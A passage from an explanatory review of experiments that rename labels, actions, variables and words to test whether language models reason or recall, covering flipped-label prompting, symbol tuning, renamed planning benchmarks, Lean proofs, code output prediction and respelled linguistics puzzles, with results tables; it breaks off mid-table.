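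| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 84.0% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 87.0% | 81.6% |

The base Llama model followed the flipped labels in 62.6 percent of its answers, so by the standard of Wei, Wei and colleagues it had begun to override its prior knowledge. Its accuracy against the original labels had been 66.4 percent with four examples and was still falling steeply at eight, where the experiment stopped. Wei, Wei and colleagues usually gave 32 examples for a task with two labels.

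Two other features of the design make models more likely to follow the prior. Every prompt included an instruction to classify the sentiment as "POS" or "NEG", which contradicts the flipped examples, and six of the eight models were instruction-tuned. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B followed the flipped labels less than the base version, in line with the PaLM results. Krishna Kumar also writes that GPT-3 could eventually flip its labels, whereas Wei, Wei and colleagues found that its accuracy only fell to chance.

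These results therefore do not really conflict with the earlier studies. The measured accuracies fit a gradual shift from relying on prior knowledge to relying on the examples. This shift depends on the number of examples, the instructions, the type of training and the model's size. Size alone predicts little within this group, since the Gemma model with 4 billion weights was less affected by the flipped labels than those with 1 billion and 12 billion.

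Krishna Kumar also argues that correctly labelled examples only refine what a model would have answered anyway. On SST-2, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer with and without examples 89.8 percent of the time. But it was right 90.4 percent of the time without examples and 92.5 percent with them, and two sets of answers that accurate must agree on at least 83 percent of the reviews. A task on which the model has a weak prior is a better test. On question pairs from Quora, examples raised the same model's accuracy from 40.6 to 78.4 percent and left only 34.9 percent of its answers the same, which looks more like replacement than refinement.

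### Symbol tuning

If models rely on the meaning of labels because training rewards it, training on arbitrary labels should make them rely more on examples. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this on instruction-tuned versions of PaLM in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained the models on 22 datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels in each prompt with ones chosen at random from about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and unrelated words. Remembering what a label meant in an earlier prompt was no help, as with the changing letters in the algebra experiments.

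They then tested the models on 11 other datasets. When the prompts used arbitrary labels, these were ones that had not occurred in the tuning. The average accuracies were as follows, with chance at 42.4 percent:

| Weights | Arbitrary labels, no instructions | | Natural labels with instructions | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Before tuning | After tuning | Before tuning | After tuning |
| 8 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 63.9% | 57.6% |
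| 62 billion | 50.5% | 60.3% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| 540 billion | 58.1% | 63.6% | 82.2% | 84.4% |

After tuning, the 8-billion-weight model did better with arbitrary labels than the 62-billion-weight model had before tuning. The smaller model got worse when the prompt included instructions and natural labels, and Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that overfitting had overridden some of its prior knowledge. The larger models improved in both conditions. Tuning also helped with problems other than classification, such as inferring from examples that a rule removes the last item of a list. Accuracy on these problems rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest, though the tuning data contained no problems of this kind.

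For flipped labels, Wei, Hou and colleagues reversed the scoring used in Jerry Wei's earlier experiments, so that a high score means the model followed the examples. Tuning raised the average score by 26.5 to 34 points, depending on the model, but only from far below chance to about chance. The tuned models clearly followed the flipped labels on a few datasets but not on others. The prompts had only four examples per class, and the tuning never included flipped labels. Training with arbitrary labels thus greatly reduces the influence of familiar word meanings but does not ensure that models follow the examples.

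### Old meanings beneath correct answers

A model can follow a new meaning while the old one still affects its predictions. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) used prompts that defined "doctor" as "forest" in a glossary and then asked for a word related to "doctor". The score was the log probability of "forest" minus that of "hospital". In the control prompt, a word with weak associations, such as "class", replaced "doctor".

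For one small Gemma model, the score was 8.0 with "doctor" and 16.8 with "class". The model overwhelmingly preferred "forest" in both cases, so an accuracy test would have missed the interference. On average, the old meaning interfered in all 11 open models Wang tested. The effect was weaker in instruction-tuned models, which had been more resistant to flipped labels in the PaLM experiments. A likely reason is that a glossary makes the user's intent explicit, while flipped examples could be mistakes.

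Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found old and new meanings side by side in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. They arranged the seven days of the week in a shuffled ring, where Monday might sit between Thursday and Sunday. The prompt listed random pairs of neighbours from this ring, and the model had to predict a valid neighbour. At first it predicted days that are adjacent in the ordinary week. It soon did so less often, and with enough pairs it mostly gave neighbours from the new ring.

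Park and colleagues then averaged the model's activity for each day and looked at the principal components of these averages, the directions in which they differ most. The first two components still showed the days in their usual weekly circle, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. When they used unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand", which have no strong order, the new structure appeared in the first two components.

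They measured how well the activity matched a new structure with

E = Σ A(i, j) · ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²,

where h(i) is the average activity for word i, A(i, j) is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all pairs of words. A low value means that neighbours have similar representations. For unrelated words, E reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. For the shuffled days, it fell in the third and fourth components.

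It is less clear that the model uses this arrangement to answer. When Park and colleagues shifted the activity for one word to another's position along the first two components, the model's top prediction on rings was a neighbour of the second word 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent without the shift. This is evidence that the arrangement has some causal role. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler account, in which induction heads copy whatever followed the current word earlier in the prompt, which is always a valid answer in this task. Switching off these heads substantially lowered accuracy.

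Park and colleagues found that accuracy didn't rise as a perfect copier's would, but real attention heads may copy imperfectly. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) tests the copying account by mixing two structures in one prompt, and reports that the model's behaviour depends on the structure in a way that simple copying doesn't predict. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions whether models represent the days as a ring. Whatever the shape of the old representation, the experiment with shuffled days shows that it persists.

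### Tests on reasoning models

The flipped-label results for very large models come from models released in 2023 or earlier, which answered without writing out their reasoning. A reasoning model might notice that the labels look reversed and then have to decide whether the user made a mistake or wants the labels swapped. Its score would partly measure that decision, unless the prompt made the user's intention clear.

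Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on such models in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, which extends Park's task. They placed ordinary words on a line or grid and showed models long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. They then gave a few examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the one two places below it. The model had to apply this rule to a new word, which requires knowing the layout rather than just repeating neighbours.

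Open models with 4 to 27 billion weights reached at most about 40 percent on this two-step rule, even though their internal activity reflected the layout. They also had trouble with the original task when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer. Simple copying would fail in the same way, because the current token is then a formatting mark instead of a word from the walk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, reasoning models since replaced by newer ones, did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly. They could infer and apply the rule, so the difficulty lay in working out the layout from the walk and using it. When Lepori and colleagues asked these two models to describe the structure behind a walk, the models often, but not always, recognized that it was a grid of the right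 size.

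## Planning, proof and programming problems with every name replaced

Some experiments change only the answer labels and leave the problem in plain English. Others replace the names inside the problem, such as those of actions in a planning puzzle, definitions in a mathematical theory or variables in a program. The prompt can state every rule needed to solve these problems, and a computer can usually check the answer.

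### One action under three sets of names

A planning problem gives a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before the solver can take it, and effects that make some facts true and others false. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on three versions of Blocksworld. This is how each version describes picking up a block x from the table:

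| | Plain | Mystery | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up x | attack x | u64y1a9apusmslxb x |
| Must be true first | x is clear | province x | tv30k33pzoulq16w x |
| | x is on the table | planet x | af9tse23ljclsqad x |
| | the hand is empty | harmony | cql4o62p1yeke3ok |
| Becomes true | the hand holds x | pain x | a46zhwykn6jvbabk x |
| Becomes false | all three conditions | all three conditions | all three conditions |

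A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 test problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

The middle column comes from Mystery Blocksworld, for years the best-known renamed test of language models. Its words are not empty symbols, since "attack" and "pain" are related in English, though not to blocks. Such words can even stop a model from answering, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no plans because its safety filter rated the prompts as possibly dangerous.

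### Mystery Blocksworld and the case for retrieval

Mystery Blocksworld is part of PlanBench, a set of planning tests that Valmeekam, Kambhampati and others created in 2022. The 600 problems have three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps. By September 2024, models had made progress on the plain version but almost none on the disguised one. These are the numbers solved without a worked example in the prompt:

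| Model | Plain, out of 600 | Mystery, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

Llama scored 62.6 percent on the plain problems, the highest of any ordinary model. A worked example helped a little on the disguised problems, but no ordinary model reached 5 percent on them. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that these models work by "approximate retrieval", producing plans that resemble their training text instead of working them out.

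They supported this with a further test, in which they added a full translation to the Mystery prompt (for example, "province x" means that block x is clear) and suggested that the model think in terms of blocks and translate its answer back. A model that could both translate and solve plain Blocksworld should then have done nearly as well as on the plain version, but GPT-4 solved only 10 percent of the problems.

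This shows that missing word meanings were not GPT-4's main obstacle, since the prompt supplied them. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 relied on retrieval, because a model that has to translate, plan and translate back can make mistakes at more steps than one that only has to plan, whether or not it uses memorized knowledge.

The last two rows of the table show results for OpenAI's first reasoning models, which were then a week old. To check whether the published Mystery words had leaked into the training data, Valmeekam and colleagues also tested o1-preview on the version with random strings, and it solved 224 problems. That is lower than its Mystery score, but it doesn't establish a leak, because the new version also had longer names and a different prompt format. The model's average time per problem rose from 40 seconds on plain problems to 83 on Mystery problems and 111 on those with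 random strings.

The researchers now described a move from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning, but they did not consider the gains general or robust. o1-preview solved only 24 percent of 110 larger problems that used plain names and needed at least 20 steps. With random strings as names, it wrongly labeled 11.5 percent of the solvable problems impossible, a mistake it never made with plain names.

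### Renaming 360 newly generated tasks

PlanBench had been public for two years when o1 appeared, so a model might have trained on its problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, avoided this by generating new ones, and they extended the study to newer models in 2026. They took eight domains, or types of planning problem, from the 2023 International Planning Competition:

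- Blocksworld
- Childsnack, making and serving sandwiches to children, some with allergies
- Floortile, in which robots paint a pattern on floor tiles
- Miconic, an elevator that takes passengers to their floors
- Rovers, planetary vehicles that collect samples and send back data
- Sokoban, pushing boxes onto marked squares
- Spanner, collecting spanners and tightening nuts
- Transport, delivering packages with a fleet of vehicles

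The researchers generated 45 tasks per domain, many far harder than PlanBench's. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps. Each prompt contained the formal description of the domain and the task, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. For the renamed version, they replaced all names of actions, objects and relations with random strings.

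They compared the models with three conventional planners, each limited to 30 minutes per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had both won tracks of the 2023 competition.

| Solver | Standard names, out of 360 | Random strings, out of 360 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
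| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | none |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | none |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | none |

The tasks were new, so the models could not have memorized their plans, and memorization can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 solved 64 fewer tasks and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer when the names were replaced. The ordinary names must have helped in some other way. They may have pointed to a familiar type of puzzle, made the effects of an action easier to track, or been shorter and easier to tell apart. On an old public benchmark, the same drops would have looked like good evidence of contamination.

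The results also show that the low scores of 2024 can't be generalized to all language models. With names replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu and more than the other two planners did. GPT-4.1 solved none, and Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably explains the large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The number of solved tasks therefore understates the effect of the new names, and the drop might have been larger with a lower limit.

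### The domains that Gemini recognized

Google's models make their reasoning visible, so Corrêa and colleagues could see that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized the domain it was solving, even though every name was a random string. For example, it identified Sokoban from a grid on which something pushes boxes. QwQ-32B likewise re-identified Blocksworld. Gemini consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

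Adding up the results by domain gives these totals:

| Model | Four recognized domains, standard names | Random strings | Four other domains, standard names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 | 97 | 141 | 134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 | 91 | 128 | 112 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 43 | 132 | 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 12 | 107 | 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net loss of seven tasks in each group. Corrêa and colleagues take the small loss in the unrecognized domains as evidence that the model's ability isn't only a matter of recalling a domain. The 134 tasks it solved there show that it can plan without explicitly identifying the puzzle.

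Recognition may have kept Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss small in the four domains it recognized, even though it lost the same share in the other four. Renaming seems to do more damage in the recognized domains. GPT-5 lost 41 percent of its solved tasks there and 17 percent in the other four, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 76 percent and 24 percent. However, Gemini is also a stronger model, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. A better test would compare tasks from the same domain that the model did and did not recognize.

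Small differences may also be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random strings than with standard names, and seven fewer Floortile tasks.

In a domain it recognized, the model could recall a method but not the plan for a new task. In Blocksworld, it often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the required towers. It may also have used remembered methods in domains it did not name. A model that infers that something moves up and down collecting passengers can draw on what it knows about elevators, even if it does not know the Miconic domain.

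### Planning errors under new names

A lower total doesn't reveal what a model did wrong. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks step by step, keeping the tasks themselves the same. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, gave these results:

| Share of names replaced | Tasks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
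| 0% | 27 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 75% | 15 |
| 100% | 16 |

The model attempted every task. Its additional failures came from malformed actions and from actions whose conditions were not met at that point in the plan. Because there were so few tasks, the 95 percent intervals are wide, running from 52 to 80 percent for the first row and from 26 to 55 percent for the last.

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the names, because renaming leaves the shortest plan unchanged. But new names can also be harder to copy. The researchers' checking program rejects a plan if an action's name doesn't match one in the prompt, so a model that plans correctly but misspells a meaningless name fails the task.

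Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, found that deliberately misleading replacement names usually hurt reasoning models much more than random English words did. When they asked DeepSeek-R1 what each replacement name stood for, it recovered most of the meanings, even in problems it had failed to solve. Models can often recover the meaning of prose made of nonsense words in a similar way. When the researchers rewrote the problems using DeepSeek-R1's own translations, the model usually planned well.

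The model had the knowledge it needed and could infer which parts applied, but did not do so reliably while planning. The result also suggests a different interpretation of GPT-4's failure with a translated Mystery prompt, because GPT-4 had to answer in the disguised terms, while DeepSeek-R1 could read and answer the problem in ordinary words.

The effect also appears when a language model develops a general planner for a whole domain instead of a plan for one task at a time. In *GenePlan* (2026), which describes such a system, removing the names from the planning files severely impaired the model's ability to produce working solutions.

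### Blocksworld rewritten as a graph

Random strings leave the form of a planning problem intact, which makes it easier to recognize. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, went further and described Blocksworld as a puzzle about a graph, a set of points called nodes joined by links. Every element of one puzzle has a counterpart in the other:

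| Blocksworld | Graph puzzle |
|---|---|
| Block | Node |
| Table | Root node |
| Hand, which holds one block | Transfer node, which can have one link |
| Block with nothing on top | Leaf, a node with no children |
| Pick up from the table | Detach from root |
| Put down on the table | Attach to root |
| Unstack from a block | Detach from a node |
| Stack on a block | Attach to a node |

In most of the tests, the goal was to collect certain blocks from different towers and stack them. If d(b) is the number of blocks on top of target block b, and there are k targets, the shortest plan has

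Σ 2·d(b) + 2(k − 1)

steps, where the sum runs over all the targets. Moving an obstacle to the table takes two steps, and so does adding each target after the first to the new tower. In one task, the model has to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover the first and three cover the second, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 steps. The prompt lists the facts about which block is on which in random order, so the model has to piece the towers together before it can start.

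The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with one worked example per prompt. It solved tasks with more than 100 target blocks in the plain version, but in the graph version it failed occasionally from about 90 targets and consistently above 150. When the height of the towers, their number and the number of targets increased together, the model again started making errors on smaller tasks in the graph version, although the largest tasks it solved were also in that version.

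Bohnet and colleagues report that successful plans had the shortest possible length. This is not quite consistent with their other figures, which show that the model solved about 58 percent of one series of tasks but only 21 percent optimally. They also found that successful plans took about 47 tokens of reasoning per step, or roughly 1,000 for the 22-step example. This steady rate suggests the model works through the towers one block at a time.

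The researchers see the graph results as evidence that the model doesn't depend on memorized tricks for stacking blocks. The results do show that it can solve the problem without any mention of blocks, hands or tables, but the names in the graph puzzle still carry meaning. "Root", "leaf", "attach" and "detach" are ordinary computer science terms for trees, and they describe the puzzle's operations accurately, so the experiment replaces one helpful vocabulary with another, less common one. The researchers suggest that the lower performance probably comes from the novelty of the wording. In the experiment by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, the same model solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with standard names and 39 with random strings, so changing how a problem is described can lower performance more than making its names meaningless.

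### Arithmetic that no longer looks like arithmetic

Proofs offer a similar test, because a theorem follows from its axioms whatever the symbols are called. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) used the Natural Number Game, an online course that builds up arithmetic from a few axioms. Players write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

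One of the axioms concerns the successor of a number, which is the next number up. It says that adding the successor of m to n gives the successor of n + m:

add n (succ m) = succ (add n m).

With invented names, the same axiom might read

kfe n (wub m) = wub (kfe n m).

A prover can still use the equation to replace one side with the other. It can also argue by induction, showing that a statement holds for the first number and that, if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. But the prover has no hint that "kfe" is addition, which has familiar properties such as giving the same result in either order.

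Li tested five models on all 68 problems in the game at six noise levels. Each model tried every problem five times at each level, for a total of 2,040 attempts per model. The noise level λ runs from 0 to 1, and each character in a name was replaced with probability λ^2.5. This replaces about 2 percent of characters at level 0.2, about 28 percent at 0.6 and all of them at 1. The program also inserted and deleted some characters. The prompt supplied the renamed definitions, the theorems proved so far and a short list of permitted proof steps.

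For each model, a statistical test compared accuracy and response time across noise levels. The p-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the noise had no effect, and values below 0.05 are conventionally called significant.

| Model | Accuracy, p-value | Response time, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
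| GPT-5 | 0.086 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.157 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.308 | below 0.0001 |

Claude and GPT-4o did significantly worse with altered names. Li concludes that these two had relied on matching familiar patterns, while the other three models, all trained for reasoning, kept the same accuracy. The test doesn't establish that all three kept the same accuracy, because GPT-5's p-value of 0.086, from five runs per level, is compatible with a real but modest drop.

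All five models took longer to answer when the names changed. Li attributes the extra time to reconstructing an unfamiliar theory, but part of it may come from reading and writing random names, which break into more tokens.

Memorization is a more plausible explanation here than in the planning study, because the game and its theorems were public long before the experiment. A model that had seen a published proof might recall it from the theorem's name, and renaming would remove that cue. But the new names may also have made the problems harder, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In their written output, none of the models translated the strange terms back into arithmetic or mentioned the standard axioms, whereas Gemini recognized Sokoban.

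Partly altered names sometimes hurt performance more than completely random ones. Li suggests that remnants of the old names distract the model. Qwen's planning results showed no such pattern apart from a one-task difference, but each name in those tests was either intact or completely replaced.

Provers are also sensitive to changes that keep the names the same. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote 488 competition-style problems in Lean into about 5,700 equivalent statements, for example by reordering terms. In one half of the benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 78.4 percent of the original statements and 71.1 percent of the rewritten ones, with eight attempts per problem. In the other half, it proved 61.7 percent of the originals and 59.7 percent of the rewritten ones.

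The drop was larger in the half that developers use to choose between versions of a model, and Olejniczak and colleagues think the prover had come to depend on the wording of those statements. Some rewritten statements were much easier than the originals. In a few cases the prover failed all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a new version. If the prover relied mainly on remembered statements, the original wording would tend to be the easiest.

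### Variable names and the output of programs

Programmers choose names to tell readers what a program is for, but the names don't affect how it runs. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, therefore tested two abilities separately by asking models to summarize programs, for which names should help, and to predict a program's output, for which names shouldn't matter.

The programs came from two benchmarks. ClassEval contains realistic code with descriptive names, such as a Minesweeper game with a function called "check_won". LiveCodeBench contains programming contest solutions whose names are mostly only one or two letters long.

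Summaries of whole ClassEval programs got much worse without the original names. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and the other three models lost 11 to 20 points. GPT-4o described line by line how one program updated a grid but did not recognize Minesweeper. Replacing the names removed information that a human reader would also use to guess a program's purpose, so the drop is weak evidence of memorization. On LiveCodeBench, where the original names revealed little, three models lost 3 to 6 points and the fourth gained slightly.

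To predict outputs, the models had to trace what a program does with a given input. Le and colleagues kept only the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and renamed them in four ways. These are the drops in accuracy, averaged over the four models:

| New names | Example | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered placeholders | var1, var2 | 3.7 points | 7.0 points |
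| Look-alike strings | strings of l and 1 | 9.3 points | 14.1 points |
| Terms from another field | adrenaline, glucagon | 1.8 points | 9.4 points |
| Misleading names | "compute_max" for a sum | 4.0 points | 3.2 points |

Accuracies vary a lot between the models in these averages. On LiveCodeBench with look-alike strings, Llama 4 Maverick fell from 80.2 to 56.4 percent and DeepSeek V3 from 99.3 to 91.8 percent. On ClassEval, Llama did slightly better with numbered placeholders than with the original names.

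Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names lead models to recall memorized outputs. To test this, they used GPT-4o to write new inputs for the programs, kept those that changed the output, and counted how often a model still gave the original output. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a match could easily be a coincidence.

On LiveCodeBench with the original names, GPT-4o gave the old output in 13 cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 9. With look-alike strings, each did so in 5 cases. With misleading names, GPT-4o did so in 2 cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 3. This is more direct evidence of memorization than any drop in score after renaming, because the old output is wrong for the new input and a model is unlikely to produce it without having memorized it. The lower counts also show that renaming weakens recall but does not always prevent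 it.

Memorization still can't explain most of the pattern in the table. Misleading names reduced old outputs the most, yet they caused the smallest drop on LiveCodeBench. Look-alike strings caused the largest drop on both benchmarks, as expected if the main difficulty was telling the variables apart. With look-alike strings, DeepSeek V3 lost 7.5 points on LiveCodeBench, where it never gave an old output, and 20.7 points on ClassEval, where it gave only two.

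Measuring how much renaming lowers performance on the new inputs alone would better isolate the effect of new names, since the benchmark did not contain the outputs for those inputs for a model to memorize. A more thorough approach is to control what the model sees in training, as Bisharat and colleagues did with renamed specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how software systems should behave.

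## The same renamed problems given to people and to models

Another way to estimate how much harder new names make a problem is to give people both the original and renamed versions. People who have never seen the puzzle, or the language it is about, cannot rely on memory, so if they score lower on the renamed version, the new names must have made it harder.

If renaming lowers people's scores about as much as a model's, the model's drop is weak evidence of memorization. Memorization or other prior knowledge becomes a more likely explanation if only the model's score drops, but it still isn't certain, because a tokenizer may break up strange strings that people can read letter by letter.

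### Respelling a language without breaking the puzzle

In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. A typical puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The solver has to work out the rules and translate new examples, which requires no prior knowledge of the language.

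A model may already know the language in a puzzle. GPT-5, for example, can translate between Welsh and English, so it could solve a Welsh puzzle without working out any rules. Khouja and colleagues therefore respelled the foreign words in 82 puzzles, making up to six new versions of each. They also replaced the language's name with "Language X" and removed clues about where it is spoken. The 1,005 original sub-questions and their respelled versions total 6,995.

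Respelling is harder than it sounds. In one puzzle, solvers have to work out the Turkish suffix that means "without". Its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word it is attached to:

| Last vowel of the word | Suffix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e or i | -siz | ev (house), evsiz |
| o or u | -suz | tuz (salt), tuzsuz |
| ö or ü | -süz | süt (milk), sütsüz |
| a or ı | -sız | para (money), parasız |

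The two vowels in each row are pronounced alike in some way. Speakers round their lips for o and u, for example, but not for e and i. A respelling can safely swap whole pairs, so that e and i become o and u, and vice versa. *Evsiz* then becomes *ovsuz* and *tuzsuz* becomes *tizsiz*, and the suffix vowel still resembles the one before it.

A careless respelling might instead exchange only e and o. *Evsiz* would become *ovsiz*, and *yolsuz* (roadless) would become *yelsuz*. Each letter would still have one replacement, and a solver with a complete list of the eight vowels could still choose the right suffix every time. But a solver who had seen only some of the vowels could no longer work out the rest, and knowing how the vowels sound would suggest the wrong suffix. This respelling breaks the condition that Işık and Li set for renaming, because the vowels are not interchangeable symbols.

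Experts in linguistics puzzles therefore wrote separate rules for each puzzle, listing which letters could be swapped. They left some words unchanged, such as a Swedish adjective that solvers have to connect with the English word "little". Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the respelled puzzles and confirmed that solvers could use the same reasoning as before.

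### What the models lost

Counting only exactly correct answers, the best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles and at most 0.48 on the respelled ones. GPT-5, which had the highest score after respelling, reached 0.81 on the easiest level but only about 0.31 on the hardest.

Khouja and colleagues also scored each question by the worst result on any of its spellings, which lowered GPT-5's score to 0.29. They take this as a sign that the models' reasoning is brittle, but the worst of several attempts would be lower than the average even if a model's mistakes had nothing to do with spelling. A model that answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time, whatever the spelling, will get all six versions right 26 percent of the time.

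To find out how many answers came from prior knowledge alone, the researchers removed the key information from the prompt, so the puzzles couldn't be solved by reasoning. GPT-4o still answered 8 percent of the original sub-questions correctly, compared with 2 percent of the respelled ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5 and 3 percent. Excluding easy guesses, such as a digit or a single letter, GPT-4o scored 7 and 1 percent. It could, for instance, give the Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales" with no examples to learn from. Respelling removed nearly all such answers, but this test doesn't measure how much a model's knowledge helps when the examples are present, as when a half-remembered word confirms a guess.

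Newer models can answer more without the examples. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, tested 53 puzzles from the same Olympiad in their original spelling:

| Model | With the examples | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.173 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.270 |

The models kept between a third and a half of their scores even when they had nothing to reason from. They may have guessed, known the languages, or remembered the answers, since the Olympiad published these puzzles between 2010 and 2025.

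Majmudar and Filatova also deleted one example from each puzzle, choosing one that contained a word needed for an answer and found nowhere else. On a Cherokee puzzle, Gemini's score rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after the deletion, even though Gemini had classified the shortened puzzle as unsolvable. This looks like recall, although a solver can sometimes rebuild a missing word from parts of other words, and the researchers ran each puzzle only once.

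### Memory of the puzzle or knowledge of the language

Khouja and colleagues could rule out memorized puzzles in one test because they had five puzzles from the 2025 contest before anyone published them online. These five were harder than most puzzles in the benchmark.

| Model | Original spelling | Respelled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% | 10 points |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% | 7 points |
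| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

All four models did worse on the respelled versions of puzzles they had never seen. As with the newly generated planning tasks, the drop can't come from memorized answers, but five puzzles are too few to measure its size. Either the models could no longer use what they knew about the languages, or the strange spelling made the puzzles harder.

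Differences between more and less widely spoken languages favour the first explanation. Khouja and colleagues used a language's number of speakers as a rough measure of how much text in it a model has seen. At the two hardest levels, respelling lowered scores more for languages with more speakers. The average drop was 0.59 for both the Japanese and the Finnish puzzle and 0.57 for the Italian one. Strange spelling alone gives no obvious reason for a larger drop in Japanese than in a language with a few thousand speakers.

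Tokenization could be such a reason. A tokenizer has learned to keep common Italian words in large pieces, and respelling breaks them up, whereas words from a rare language were in small pieces already. The researchers checked this with Aya 23, a multilingual open model with 35 billion weights:

| How the foreign text was split | Original spelling | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% |
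| Dashes between characters | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| One token per character | 5.3% | 3.5% |

Splitting the text differently did not improve scores on the respelled puzzles, so Khouja and colleagues argue that tokenization doesn't explain why models score lower on them than on the originals. But when the text is split with dashes, the gap shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.6 because scores on the original puzzles fall. Familiar tokens may therefore account for part of the gap, though the scores are too low for the experiment to settle the question.

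### The trial with 172 people

To estimate how much harder the new spelling makes the puzzles for people, Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 participants online and randomly gave half of them an original puzzle and the other half a respelled one. All had a university degree and spoke only English. Each was given one of six puzzles from the two easiest levels, which are meant for children aged 10 to 14. They had up to 45 minutes and could earn a bonus for a good score. The researchers reworded the instructions and changed some of the words so that participants couldn't look up the published answers.

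People's average score fell from 21.70 percent to 16.00 percent after the respelling, according to the study's appendix. The main text reports this as a decrease of 5.70 percent, but it is a decrease of 5.70 percentage points, or 26 percent of the original score. Random guessing would have scored about 9 percent, so the respelling removed nearly half of people's advantage over chance.

The estimate is very uncertain. After adjusting for how many people got each puzzle, Khouja and colleagues put the drop at 5.80 points, with a standard error of 3.07 and a p-value of 0.059. The 95 percent interval runs roughly from a drop of 12 points to no drop. A second test gave a p-value of 0.041, but it was one-sided, meaning it checked only for a drop. Half of the participants did no better than chance, so part of the measured difference comes from comparing people who hadn't understood the puzzle in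 either spelling.

The average also hides large differences between the puzzles, each of which had only 13 to 15 people per version:

| Language | People, original | People, respelled | Models, original | Models, respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
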